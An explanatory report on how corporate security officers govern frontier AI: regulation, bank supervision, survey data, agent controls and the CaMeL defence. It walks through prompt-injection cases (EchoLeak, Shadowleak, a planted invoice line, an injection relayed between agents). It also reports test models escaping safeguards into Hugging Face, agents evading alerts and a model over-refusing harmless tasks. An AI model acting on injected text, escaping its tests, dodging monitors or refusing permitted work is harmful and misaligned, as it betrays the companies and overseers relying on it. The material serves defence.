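# How corporate security officers manage the risks of frontier AI when few laws apply

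## The security officer's job, the risks and the rules in force

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for a company's information security. Titles vary (chief security officer, head of information security), and "security officer" covers all of them. The job is to know what systems and data the company has, decide who may access them, fix flaws before intruders find them, check suppliers, and take charge when something goes wrong. A well-run company keeps an incident response plan, which is a written, rehearsed procedure for detecting, containing, investigating and reporting a breach.

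Since 2023 a growing share of the job has concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, usually called labs, train them; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Almost every other company that uses a frontier model, such as a bank or a drug maker, pays for access to one it did not build and cannot inspect, then connects it to its own records and software. Few laws govern how companies do this, so the decisions fall to people inside the company, very often the security officer.

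### Who holds the post, and why AI landed there

In 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. It found that 49% of the organizations had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. Some of the others will assign the same duties to someone with another title. Smaller firms, which the survey left out, are probably less likely to have a CISO.

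Security officers commonly report to the chief information officer, who runs the company's technology, though some report to the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the general counsel. The choice matters for AI because the chief information officer is often the person told to roll out the new tools. A security officer who reports to them and wants to delay a rollout has to persuade the boss whose project it is. Some companies deal with this by giving the security officer direct access to the board.

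AI seems to have become the security officer's job, though no statute assigned it, because the first practical question about a chatbot was what company data may go into it. Security teams already answered that question for every other outside service, managed accounts and permissions, and rehearsed failures. Legal, compliance and risk teams might have competed for the work but were often absent. Only 11% of the technology leaders in Deloitte's survey named those functions as critical to their objectives.

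Advisory firms disagree about whether the security officer should own the results of a company's AI use. *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, concludes that the AI mission "belongs to the CISO". Deloitte recommends a narrower role, in which the security officer designs the controls and the escalation path but does not become the default owner of the business outcome. Under its approach, each significant use of AI has a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk, and a written map settles in advance who can approve the system, who can pause it, and which events trigger a pause automatically. Both firms sell advice to these executives, so neither is neutral, but Deloitte's division of labour looks sounder. A security officer can cut off an AI system's access in minutes but has no special competence to judge, for example, whether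 the system is lending to the right people. IANS itself concedes that bias, regulation and transparency extend beyond the traditional scope of security.

Deloitte also proposes measures of whether such arrangements work, such as the share of AI systems with a named owner and the time it takes to revoke a system's access. Few companies would score well yet. Deloitte found that 21% of organizations have mature governance of autonomous AI, while 80% of automation leaders plan to speed up their investment in the technology.

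### Four ways a frontier model can hurt a company

The most familiar danger is **data handed to the model**. When an employee pastes a draft contract into a public chatbot to get a summary, the text goes to the lab's servers, and the lab's terms determine how long it stays there and whether it can be used in later training. A company can negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the lab keeps no copy of a customer's inputs and outputs. Or it can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines, so that the text never leaves. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but also offers them through its website. In IANS's polling, 90% of organizations said they completely block the website, and over 65% restrict access mainly because of DeepSeek's ties to China. Whatever an employee types into the website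 goes to DeepSeek, while a properly isolated copy of the model on the company's own server sends nothing back, although it may have other flaws.

Another risk is **an agent that misuses its permissions**. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending mail or changing files. An agent can go wrong on its own, or an outsider can steer it by prompt injection, which is text placed in a document, mail or web page that the AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line telling the agent that reads it to forward the finance department's mailbox. The standard defence, which predates AI, is least privilege, meaning that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent that can read invoices but cannot send mail would be unable to forward the mailbox.

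In the best-known case so far, experimental OpenAI models escaped their safeguards during the lab's own testing in the summer of 2026 and got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several large and mid-sized US banks then tightened control of their own agents, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. They now limit how long an agent can work without stopping, put passwords and activity records out of its reach, and plan how to keep operating if they have to shut it down. The article relies on unnamed sources, who also said that no bank had suffered such an incident.

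**A vendor that fails or withdraws service** can harm a company without any breach. In June 2026 a US government order took two frontier models offline. The National Law Review describes developers withdrawing newly released models on national security grounds. Labs can also restrict access, opening a model or its riskier abilities only to customers they have vetted. In July 2026 euro zone banks still had no access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusually strong hacking skills.

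The security officer's tool here is vendor assurance, the evidence and contract terms a customer uses to check that a supplier is safe to rely on. It matters to banks because about a third of cyber incidents at euro area banks from early 2025 to September 2026 came from outside suppliers, according to European Central Bank (ECB) figures in Income Magazine's *BCE*. A relatively small share of the major incidents were malicious. Those suppliers provide IT of every kind, so the figure reflects banks' exposure to vendors in general and is weak evidence about AI labs in particular. Nearly 80% of the organizations in IANS's polling were pursuing several AI vendors at once. IANS attributes this to matching tools to the infrastructure a business unit already has, and a company with several vendors may still have no substitute ready for a given task.

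**Attackers who use AI** threaten even companies that have never bought a model. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). AI mainly speeds up attacks. The National Law Review cites an incident response firm's report on a lone attacker who extorted a global company in under 72 hours, work that would once have taken weeks.

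Defenders can use the same abilities, but fixing the flaws they find can take many more staff. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to fix flaws that AI models had found, adding to the 3,000 people already working in that area, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, did not say how serious the flaws were, and said the models' developers are also trying to sell the bank their services.

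### The rules as they stand

Some binding law does exist. The table sorts the main rules by who must obey them.

| Who must obey | Rule | What it demands | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content; for the most advanced models, measures against large-scale harm | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
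| Labs | California's frontier AI transparency act (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state | Signed September 2025; start date 1 January 2026 |
| Labs | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Signed December 2025; start date 1 January 2027 |
| Companies that use models | EU AI Act, transparency | Disclose deepfakes; tell people when emotion recognition or biometric sorting is at work | Since 2 August 2026 |
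| Companies that use models | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Controls on uses such as recruitment and credit assessment | From 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Companies listed in the US | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule | Disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material | Adopted 2023 |
| Regulated sector: EU finance | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Manage IT risk, report major incidents, test defences, control suppliers and plan exits from them | Since 17 January 2025 |
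| Regulated sector: US banks | Federal incident notification rule | Tell the supervisor of a serious computer incident within 36 hours | Since 2022 |

The EU's rules for labs have the most force. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include every frontier model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the providers of these models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of receiving these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from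 the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

California's law applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took an exceptional amount of computing to train. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. New York's statute covers similar ground. Both laws could face federal lawsuits, since a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

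Companies that only use a model have much lighter duties. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* lists what the AI Act already requires of them, which is mostly disclosure, such as labelling deepfakes or telling people that a system is reading their emotions. The Act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and asks companies to support their staff's AI literacy. The stricter rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and warns companies not to plan on another extension. The postponed rules include the closest thing in the Act to vendor assurance, an article that sets out the information, technical access and help a supplier owes to a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The article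 also requires written agreements with suppliers of models.

Breach rules apply whether or not AI was involved. A listed company that loses customer records through a badly configured AI agent faces the same SEC disclosure deadline as one that loses them to a stolen password, and US states have their own laws on notifying the people affected. These rules cover what a company must do after harm has occurred and leave the choice of precautions mostly to the company.

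DORA bears most directly on the security officer's work. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage all their IT risk, including risk from suppliers. It does not mention frontier models, but it covers a model that a bank rents over the internet, because that is an outside IT service like any other. Other critical sectors, including energy and health, fall under NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity directive that member states put into national law.

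### Supervisors who ask instead of ordering

Banks face more pressure than the table shows. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly (Euronews, 2026, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*). The recipients include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and dates.

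The plans had to cover immediate work first, including protecting internet-facing systems, patching faster and in greater volume, improving detection, and checking that oversight of suppliers still suits the threat. Longer-term items included replacing outdated systems and rehearsing responses to fast-moving attacks. Buch told banks to assume that intruders will get through the outer defences. According to the letter, banks also remain "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced IT services, so a bank cannot shift responsibility to its AI vendor when something fails.

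The letter rests on DORA, which is law, and asks banks to resolve open supervisory findings. But the ECB planned no penalties for missing the deadline, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). It intends to compare banks' plans and can press individual banks that fall behind. It also moved an annual IT questionnaire from September to the following February to free up staff. In November the ECB reported that 92% of the banks it supervises had deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier risk and IT controls, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar*. It promised on-site inspections for 2027 to 2029. In the same review it halved the number of new corrective measures it imposed on banks, and only 12% of the new measures dealt with operational risk.

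Officials at other central banks disagreed with the ECB's method more than with its diagnosis. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reported that on the day of the letter Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the warning sensible and added, "It's not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring banks and supervisors together to share what they know about weaknesses. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke the same day in favour of a lighter touch for lower-risk uses. One clear advantage of a deadline over a conversation is that it produces documents a supervisor can compare. A month after the plans fell due, nobody could measure whether the deadline had also made banks safer.

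By June 2026 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were using routine examinations to ask lenders where they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending and sanctions screening. They also asked whether a bank has a "kill switch" to shut a system down and who has the authority to use it. They asked about vendors and their subcontractors, and whether the bank has an exit plan if a vendor suffers a safety breach. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the examinations.

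By October the regulators were also asking about AI agents, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had joined in. Khaleej Times, again relying on unnamed sources, reports that the three agencies were asking what limits banks put on agents, who approves and monitors their actions, whether a bank can trace an agent's decisions afterwards, and how it would shut an autonomous system down. The agencies declined to comment. In both accounts, the regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. For AI they rely on existing frameworks for model risk, third-party risk and consumer protection. Guidance, such as New York's on vendors, goes further than asking questions but is not a rule either.

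A bank's security officer would be unwise to treat such questions as optional, because an examiner will probably remember being told that nobody can switch off an agent. But the examiner has no AI-specific standard to hold the bank to, and retailers and software companies outside the regulated sectors have no examiner to ask them these questions.

### What "weak regulation" means here

The table above shows that some rules already apply to AI. Labs must provide documents and incident reports, mostly to governments and the public, and companies are held responsible for harm after it happens. But no general rule in the EU or the United States specifies what controls an ordinary company must place on a frontier model it uses, or what security evidence a lab must give that company before it signs a contract.

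The law leaves a different gap for each of the four dangers. Privacy law restricts what personal data a company may give a model, but only the company's own policy and contracts protect its source code and business plans. No general rule limits an agent's permissions or requires an off switch. The AI Act obliges labs to pass documentation to "downstream providers", meaning firms that build the model into their own systems, but a company that only subscribes to a chatbot does not qualify. No rule in the table obliges a lab to keep a model available, so continuity depends on the contract and the customer's own preparations. The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk that attackers will use them in cyber offence. US federal policy leaves this largely to voluntary safeguards, which are protective measures that a lab or company adopts without a legal requirement.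 The executive order of June 2026 set up a review of new models that is expressly not a permit, and the White House Accord of September consists of voluntary commitments.

Where no specific AI law applies, US law often imposes a general duty of "reasonable security". The National Law Review argues that faster, AI-run attacks are changing what counts as reasonable, and sensibly recommends that companies keep a register of their AI risks alongside an incident response plan. Because the standard is so flexible, a company may learn only after a breach, from a court or a regulator, that its precautions fell short.

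Even the EU's rules for labs may not cover models still in testing. Some legal experts say the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A case may soon test that interpretation. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that broke out of their tests and attacked other organizations. It could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, though a Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the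 replies.

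## 2023 to mid-2026: from banning chatbots to limiting what AI agents may do

In February 2023 several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, mostly under their existing rules for outside software. Samsung went further that May, banning generative AI tools on company devices after its engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. OpenAI's consumer terms allowed the company to use such conversations to improve its models.

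Only a minority of organizations still ban AI tools outright. In a 2026 survey for the security vendor Check Point, 19% of 1,042 security and IT professionals said their organizations simply block external AI tools, according to TechInformed. Employees found the tools useful, and the labs began to sell them on better terms. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 with a promise not to train on customers' data. Security teams could then keep a list of approved tools, each under a business contract, and block or discourage the rest.

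Security people often add that bans fail because staff get around them. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app and said that "blocking access doesn't work", according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). The identity software firm Okta warns in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) that blocking alone drives use further underground. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 1,253 security professionals, makes the same claim about agents, noting that 10% of organizations prohibit them while 23% report "shadow" use, which the IT department does not know about. But the five possible answers add up to 100%, so each respondent seems to have picked only one, which would mean that the organizations reporting shadow use are not the ones with bans. Banning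 a tool without offering an alternative probably does invite workarounds, but these figures don't show it.

An approved list is also hard to enforce. Only 12% of Cybersecurity Insiders' respondents could reliably tell an employee's personal account from the company's account on the same AI service, and the contract protects only the company account. Older filters look for patterns such as card numbers or project names, so they miss text that an AI has reworded, and 46% of respondents said rewording usually defeats their filters. In February 2026, 45% of technology executives in a poll of 500 US business leaders reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorized AI tools within the past year, according to EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026).

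### What changed when assistants could fetch and send

A simple chatbot receives only what an employee gives it, but an assistant connected to company mail and files retrieves material itself, including messages from strangers, and the employee may never look at that material.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mail, documents and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security privately showed Microsoft that an attacker could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could treat text in the email as an instruction, gather confidential material and send it to the attacker, with no visible sign of the theft. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

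Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the flaw the first known case of a prompt injection taking data out of an AI system in commercial use, but the only recorded thefts are the researchers' own demonstrations. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

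The usual defences gave security officers little help, because the attacker needed no stolen password or malware and Copilot read only what the employee had a right to read. Microsoft had built a filter to catch messages of this type, but the researchers got past it. Customers could not repair the flaw themselves, but they could decide how much Copilot could read. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly also added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts, though an assistant set up that way will sometimes miss a relevant email.

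### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak was possible only because Copilot could read private data, took in content from an untrusted outsider, and had a channel through which information could leave. Security designers now try to avoid giving one agent all three.

The reason is that a model receives its user's request and the documents it consults as one body of text, and developers have no dependable way to make it obey only the request. They can train it to ignore instructions inside documents, or filter documents before it sees them. Both help, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a study of agent defences, that neither gives a hard guarantee. It is safer to assume that anyone who can get an agent to read their text can sometimes steer it, and then to ask what a stranger could make the agent do.

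If an agent cannot send anything out, a stranger can make it give an employee a bad answer but cannot use it to collect the company's files. An agent without access to private data has nothing valuable to leak. If an agent works only with documents the company wrote itself, outsiders have nowhere to put instructions for it.

The rule addresses only theft of information, so it doesn't stop a stranger from persuading an agent to delete records or pay a bill. Outward channels are also easy to overlook, since a web search or a calendar invitation can carry data out just as an email can. Many of the agents companies most want need all three capabilities. A customer service agent, for example, has to read a customer's message, look up the account and reply. Companies have to find other ways to limit the damage such agents can do.

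### Six controls and what they cost

In 2026, Global Security Mag asked security practitioners how companies should control agents, and several recommended much the same measures. Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, said the fixes "aren't new", and most do come from the way companies already handle contractors and automated software. These recommendations are professional opinion from people whose firms sell security services. It's easy to explain why each measure should work, but measurements of how well it works are much harder to find.

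The list starts with a separate identity for each agent, meaning its own account in the company's directory. If an agent uses an employee's login, or an account that several programs share, nobody can tell after an incident who or what took a given action, and the security team cannot shut out the agent without shutting out the account's other users. Separate accounts add administrative work because each one needs an owner, a stated purpose and a deletion date, and the number of them grows quickly. In Cybersecurity Insiders' survey, 78% of respondents expected accounts belonging to software to grow faster than human ones over the following year.

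The next control is to limit an agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys it uses to log in. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, wants credentials that cover one task and expire when it is done. Narrow scope applies the principle of least privilege to agents, and early expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. These limits take engineering time and interrupt jobs. An agent that lacks a permission halfway through its work stops, and the quickest fix is to widen the permission and leave it that way. That may be part of the reason agents already hold so much power. Among Cybersecurity Insiders' respondents, 53% had given AI tools the ability to change data in collaboration software, 40% in email, 25% in code repositories and 8% in identity providers, the systems that create accounts and grant rights. An agent with that ability in an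 identity provider could give itself any other permission.

Capuano also wants agents to run on a separate part of the network that blocks outgoing connections except to approved destinations, a rule engineers call "default-deny egress". It stops a manipulated agent from sending data to a stranger's server, and it would keep an agent that exceeds its task out of other companies' systems. But someone has to maintain the list of destinations, and the rule badly hampers any agent that searches the open web. It also does little to contain an agent that runs on the vendor's machines. In 2025 researchers reported Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool through which a crafted email could make the tool send out data from a connected Gmail inbox. The data would have left from OpenAI's side, so a customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis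 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.

Human approval is the control people argue about most. Capuano would require it for anything that writes, deletes, moves money or touches live systems, until the company has enough history with the agent to justify dropping the requirement. Approval catches errors that nobody can undo, but it slows work and takes up people's attention. Ryan McCurdy, a vice president at the database software company Liquibase, objected that putting a person in front of every decision defeats much of the reason for using agents. He would define beforehand what an agent may do and enforce those rules automatically when it acts. Bankers and insurers at round tables in late 2025 also questioned the idea of a "human in the loop" because of the rise of agents, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

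The two positions are closer than they seem, because Capuano's list leaves out everything an agent only reads. McCurdy is right about volume, since a person who gets 200 requests a day will probably start approving them unread, which delays work without protecting the company. Human approval seems to work best when it is rarely required and automatic limits cover the other actions.

Logs prevent nothing by themselves, but they help people notice problems sooner, and investigators depend on them afterwards. Capuano advises giving each action its own record, instead of leaving it in a chat transcript, and sending the records to the system the security team already watches. Calderone thinks agents are easier to monitor than people because their work is so narrow that any departure from it stands out. He adds that the agent should not be able to see the monitoring system, because it might learn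 which actions trigger alerts and avoid them. Logging takes up storage and analysts' time, and it creates a new store of sensitive material, because a full record of an agent's work contains much of what the agent read.

The last item is an off switch that someone is responsible for and has tested, which limits how long an incident lasts. Stopping the program may not be enough if its credentials still work, so the switch should cancel those too, which is simple only if the agent has its own account. Using the switch also stops whatever work the agent was doing, so employees need a way to do it by hand. The person responsible may also be asleep or react too slowly. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of this expert group, which the Bank convenes, suggested "predefined circuit breakers" for some higher-risk uses. A circuit breaker halts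 the system automatically when its activity passes a set limit.

### An invented example: the agent that pays invoices

In this invented example, a manufacturer receives 400 supplier invoices a week by email and pays them from an account that holds €6 million. An AI agent reads the finance mailbox, checks each invoice and pays it. Employees review the list of payments every working morning, so an attack that begins after Friday's check can go unnoticed until Monday morning.

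Each row of the table adds one restriction to those above it.

| Restriction added | What an attacker could still do | Largest loss by Monday |
|---|---|---|
| None. The agent can send mail, edit suppliers' bank details and pay any sum | Pay themselves and have the mailbox forwarded | €6 million and the contents of the mailbox |
| The agent cannot send mail, and can connect only to the mailbox, the ledger and the bank | Pay themselves | €6 million |
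| The agent cannot edit bank details and can pay only accounts on the supplier list | A stranger gains nothing; a dishonest supplier can send false invoices | €6 million |
| A person approves every payment above €10,000 | The dishonest supplier sends 600 invoices of €10,000 each | €6 million |
| Without approval, no supplier can receive more than €20,000 a day | The supplier stays within the daily limit | €60,000 per dishonest supplier |
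| The agent's payment credential works only on working days | The same, on Friday alone | €20,000 per dishonest supplier |

The approval threshold does not reduce the maximum loss on its own, because a supplier can split a large false invoice into small ones. The daily limit does reduce it. The supplier list leaves the maximum loss unchanged, but it means that only existing suppliers, whose names and bank accounts the company already knows, could take the money, rather than any stranger with the company's email address. A security officer who looked only at the maximum loss would undervalue the list.

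Suppose 60 of the 400 weekly invoices exceed the €10,000 approval threshold and each approval takes five minutes, for a total of five hours a week. Cutting the threshold to €1,000 might send 300 invoices to a person, which would take 25 hours, but the largest loss would not change because the daily limit determines it.

These limits work only if the bank or the payment system enforces them. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than €10,000 is not enough, because a cleverly written invoice could override it.

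### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The controls above limit the harm a stranger can do by steering an agent. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, aims to prevent the steering by changing how the agent works. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models.

One model does the planning. It receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the contents of any email or document, and writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as the amount on an invoice, but it has no tools and so cannot act. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a security rule before every action. In the invented company,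 a hidden line telling the agent to forward the mailbox would have no effect, because the program contains no forwarding step and the line cannot add one.

A false amount or bank account would still get through, because the program expects data of that kind. Stopping them requires a rule such as "pay only accounts on the supplier list", so CaMeL complements the limits in the table.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. They adapted a standard test of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, so that a coordinating agent assigned the work to two to four specialist agents. They ran the tasks with five models, with and without CaMeL, then tried 949 attacks on each setup. They set no security rules, so the results reflect the separation alone. The last column of tasks covers multi-CaMeL, their extension of the design.

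| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
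| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. In a second test, on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about five points and the five models' scores by an average of 21.6 points.

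Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before reading anything. An ordinary agent can take an extra step if an email calls for one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow its program. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these steps, and they generally lost fewer tasks.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without an added defense, while using CaMeL means giving up 13 points of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues still defend using CaMeL because the attacks in the test were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker adapts, and because a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model it included. That seems right for an agent that can move money, since an attacker may need only one success in 10,000 attempts. For an agent that summarizes news, the loss of usefulness would probably do more harm than the attacks.

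The study also found a gap in CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then had three agents, each using CaMeL, send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The agent that read the database ignored the instruction, and so did the coordinator. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted text inside, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the coordinator's requests as trustworthy, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also co-wrote CaMeL, which makes the finding against CaMeL easier to trust than the good results for Multi-CaMeL.

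Other groups have tested looser forms of separation. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026), from a laboratory of the security vendor Trend Micro, used 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent. When the work was split between an agent that reads and an agent that acts, only about two still succeeded. The attacks were written for the undivided agent, so the result is weak evidence of how the split would fare against an attacker who knows about it. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which the exploring agent may send the acting agent only short hints. The operator can allow longer hints for more usefulness or shorter ones for more safety, but the design gives no formal guarantee.

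A company that builds its own agents can adopt these designs, but one that rents a finished assistant can use only controls outside the model until the vendor adopts them.

### How many companies do this

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies have written AI policies but far fewer have put in place the controls to enforce them. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 66% of the 113 CISOs surveyed had a stand-alone AI policy. The table gives figures that relate more closely to the controls described above.

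| Practice | Share of organizations | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a formal register of approved AI tools | 60% | IANS, 113 CISOs |
| Periodically audit that inventory | 23% | IANS |
| Include software accounts, such as agents', in access reviews | 14% | IANS |
| Log and monitor prompts | 31% | IANS |
| Are confident they can identify all their agents | 47% | Okta, 306 security executives |
| Give agents shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions | 21% | Okta |
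| Can revoke an agent's access within minutes | 26% | Okta |
| Can reliably stop a risky AI action before it completes | 9% | Cybersecurity Insiders, 1,253 security professionals |

The drop from 60% to 14% is the most informative of IANS's figures. A register lists the tools a company has allowed. An access review, in which someone checks accounts and removes rights that are no longer needed, keeps an agent's permissions narrow after the first month. Most companies already do such reviews for employees, so including agents should take fairly little extra work. The difficulty is probably that many lack a list of agents to review, since only 21% in the same survey kept a dedicated inventory of software accounts.

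Financial firms seem more careful. The UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published their latest AI survey on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that completed it in full had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most of the agents made recommendations and left the decision to a person. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. So very few of these firms would let an agent do what the one in the invented example does.

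The regulators had nothing to sell, but their sample was small and self-selected. The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, and firms with badly run agents had little reason to take part. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered in full, so the 2% with broad autonomy amounts to about two firms.

### Why the surveys disagree

Nearly every other figure comes from a company with something to sell. Okta sells identity management for agents, and its report recommends its own product. Netskope, which sells tools that inspect company traffic, distributes the Cybersecurity Insiders report, whose priorities include inspecting traffic in real time. The numbers may still be accurate, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, and its sales team benefits more from a survey that finds problems.

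Surveys differ widely on how many respondents say they can stop an AI agent. In Okta's survey, 26% said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes. In a survey of 1,754 senior leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, according to EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). Cybersecurity Insiders' 9% is for a harder task, stopping a risky action before it completes, but a difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain the gap between 26% and 65%. EY mostly asked chief executives and their peers, while Okta asked people who run security, and executives further from the controls may think better of them. EY says that its results are self-reported and that it did not assess whether anyone's controls work. A security officer can get a better answer in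 an afternoon by revoking a test agent's access without warning and timing what happens.

Incident figures vary even more. EY found that 99% of organizations had a problem with an agent in a year, but it counted errors that someone blocked before they did harm and did not measure severity. Nearly half of respondents to a survey by the governance software firm OneTrust reported AI taking unapproved actions, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). In Cybersecurity Insiders' survey, 37% reported an operational problem caused by AI, and 8% called the disruption significant. The 8% is probably the most useful figure for a board because it describes consequences.

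Differing definitions also explain why banks seem much more cautious than everyone else. In the survey that Help Net Security reported in November, more than half of the 3,600 managers said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. That standard is much easier to meet than broad autonomy, and the question covered older automation software as well as agents.

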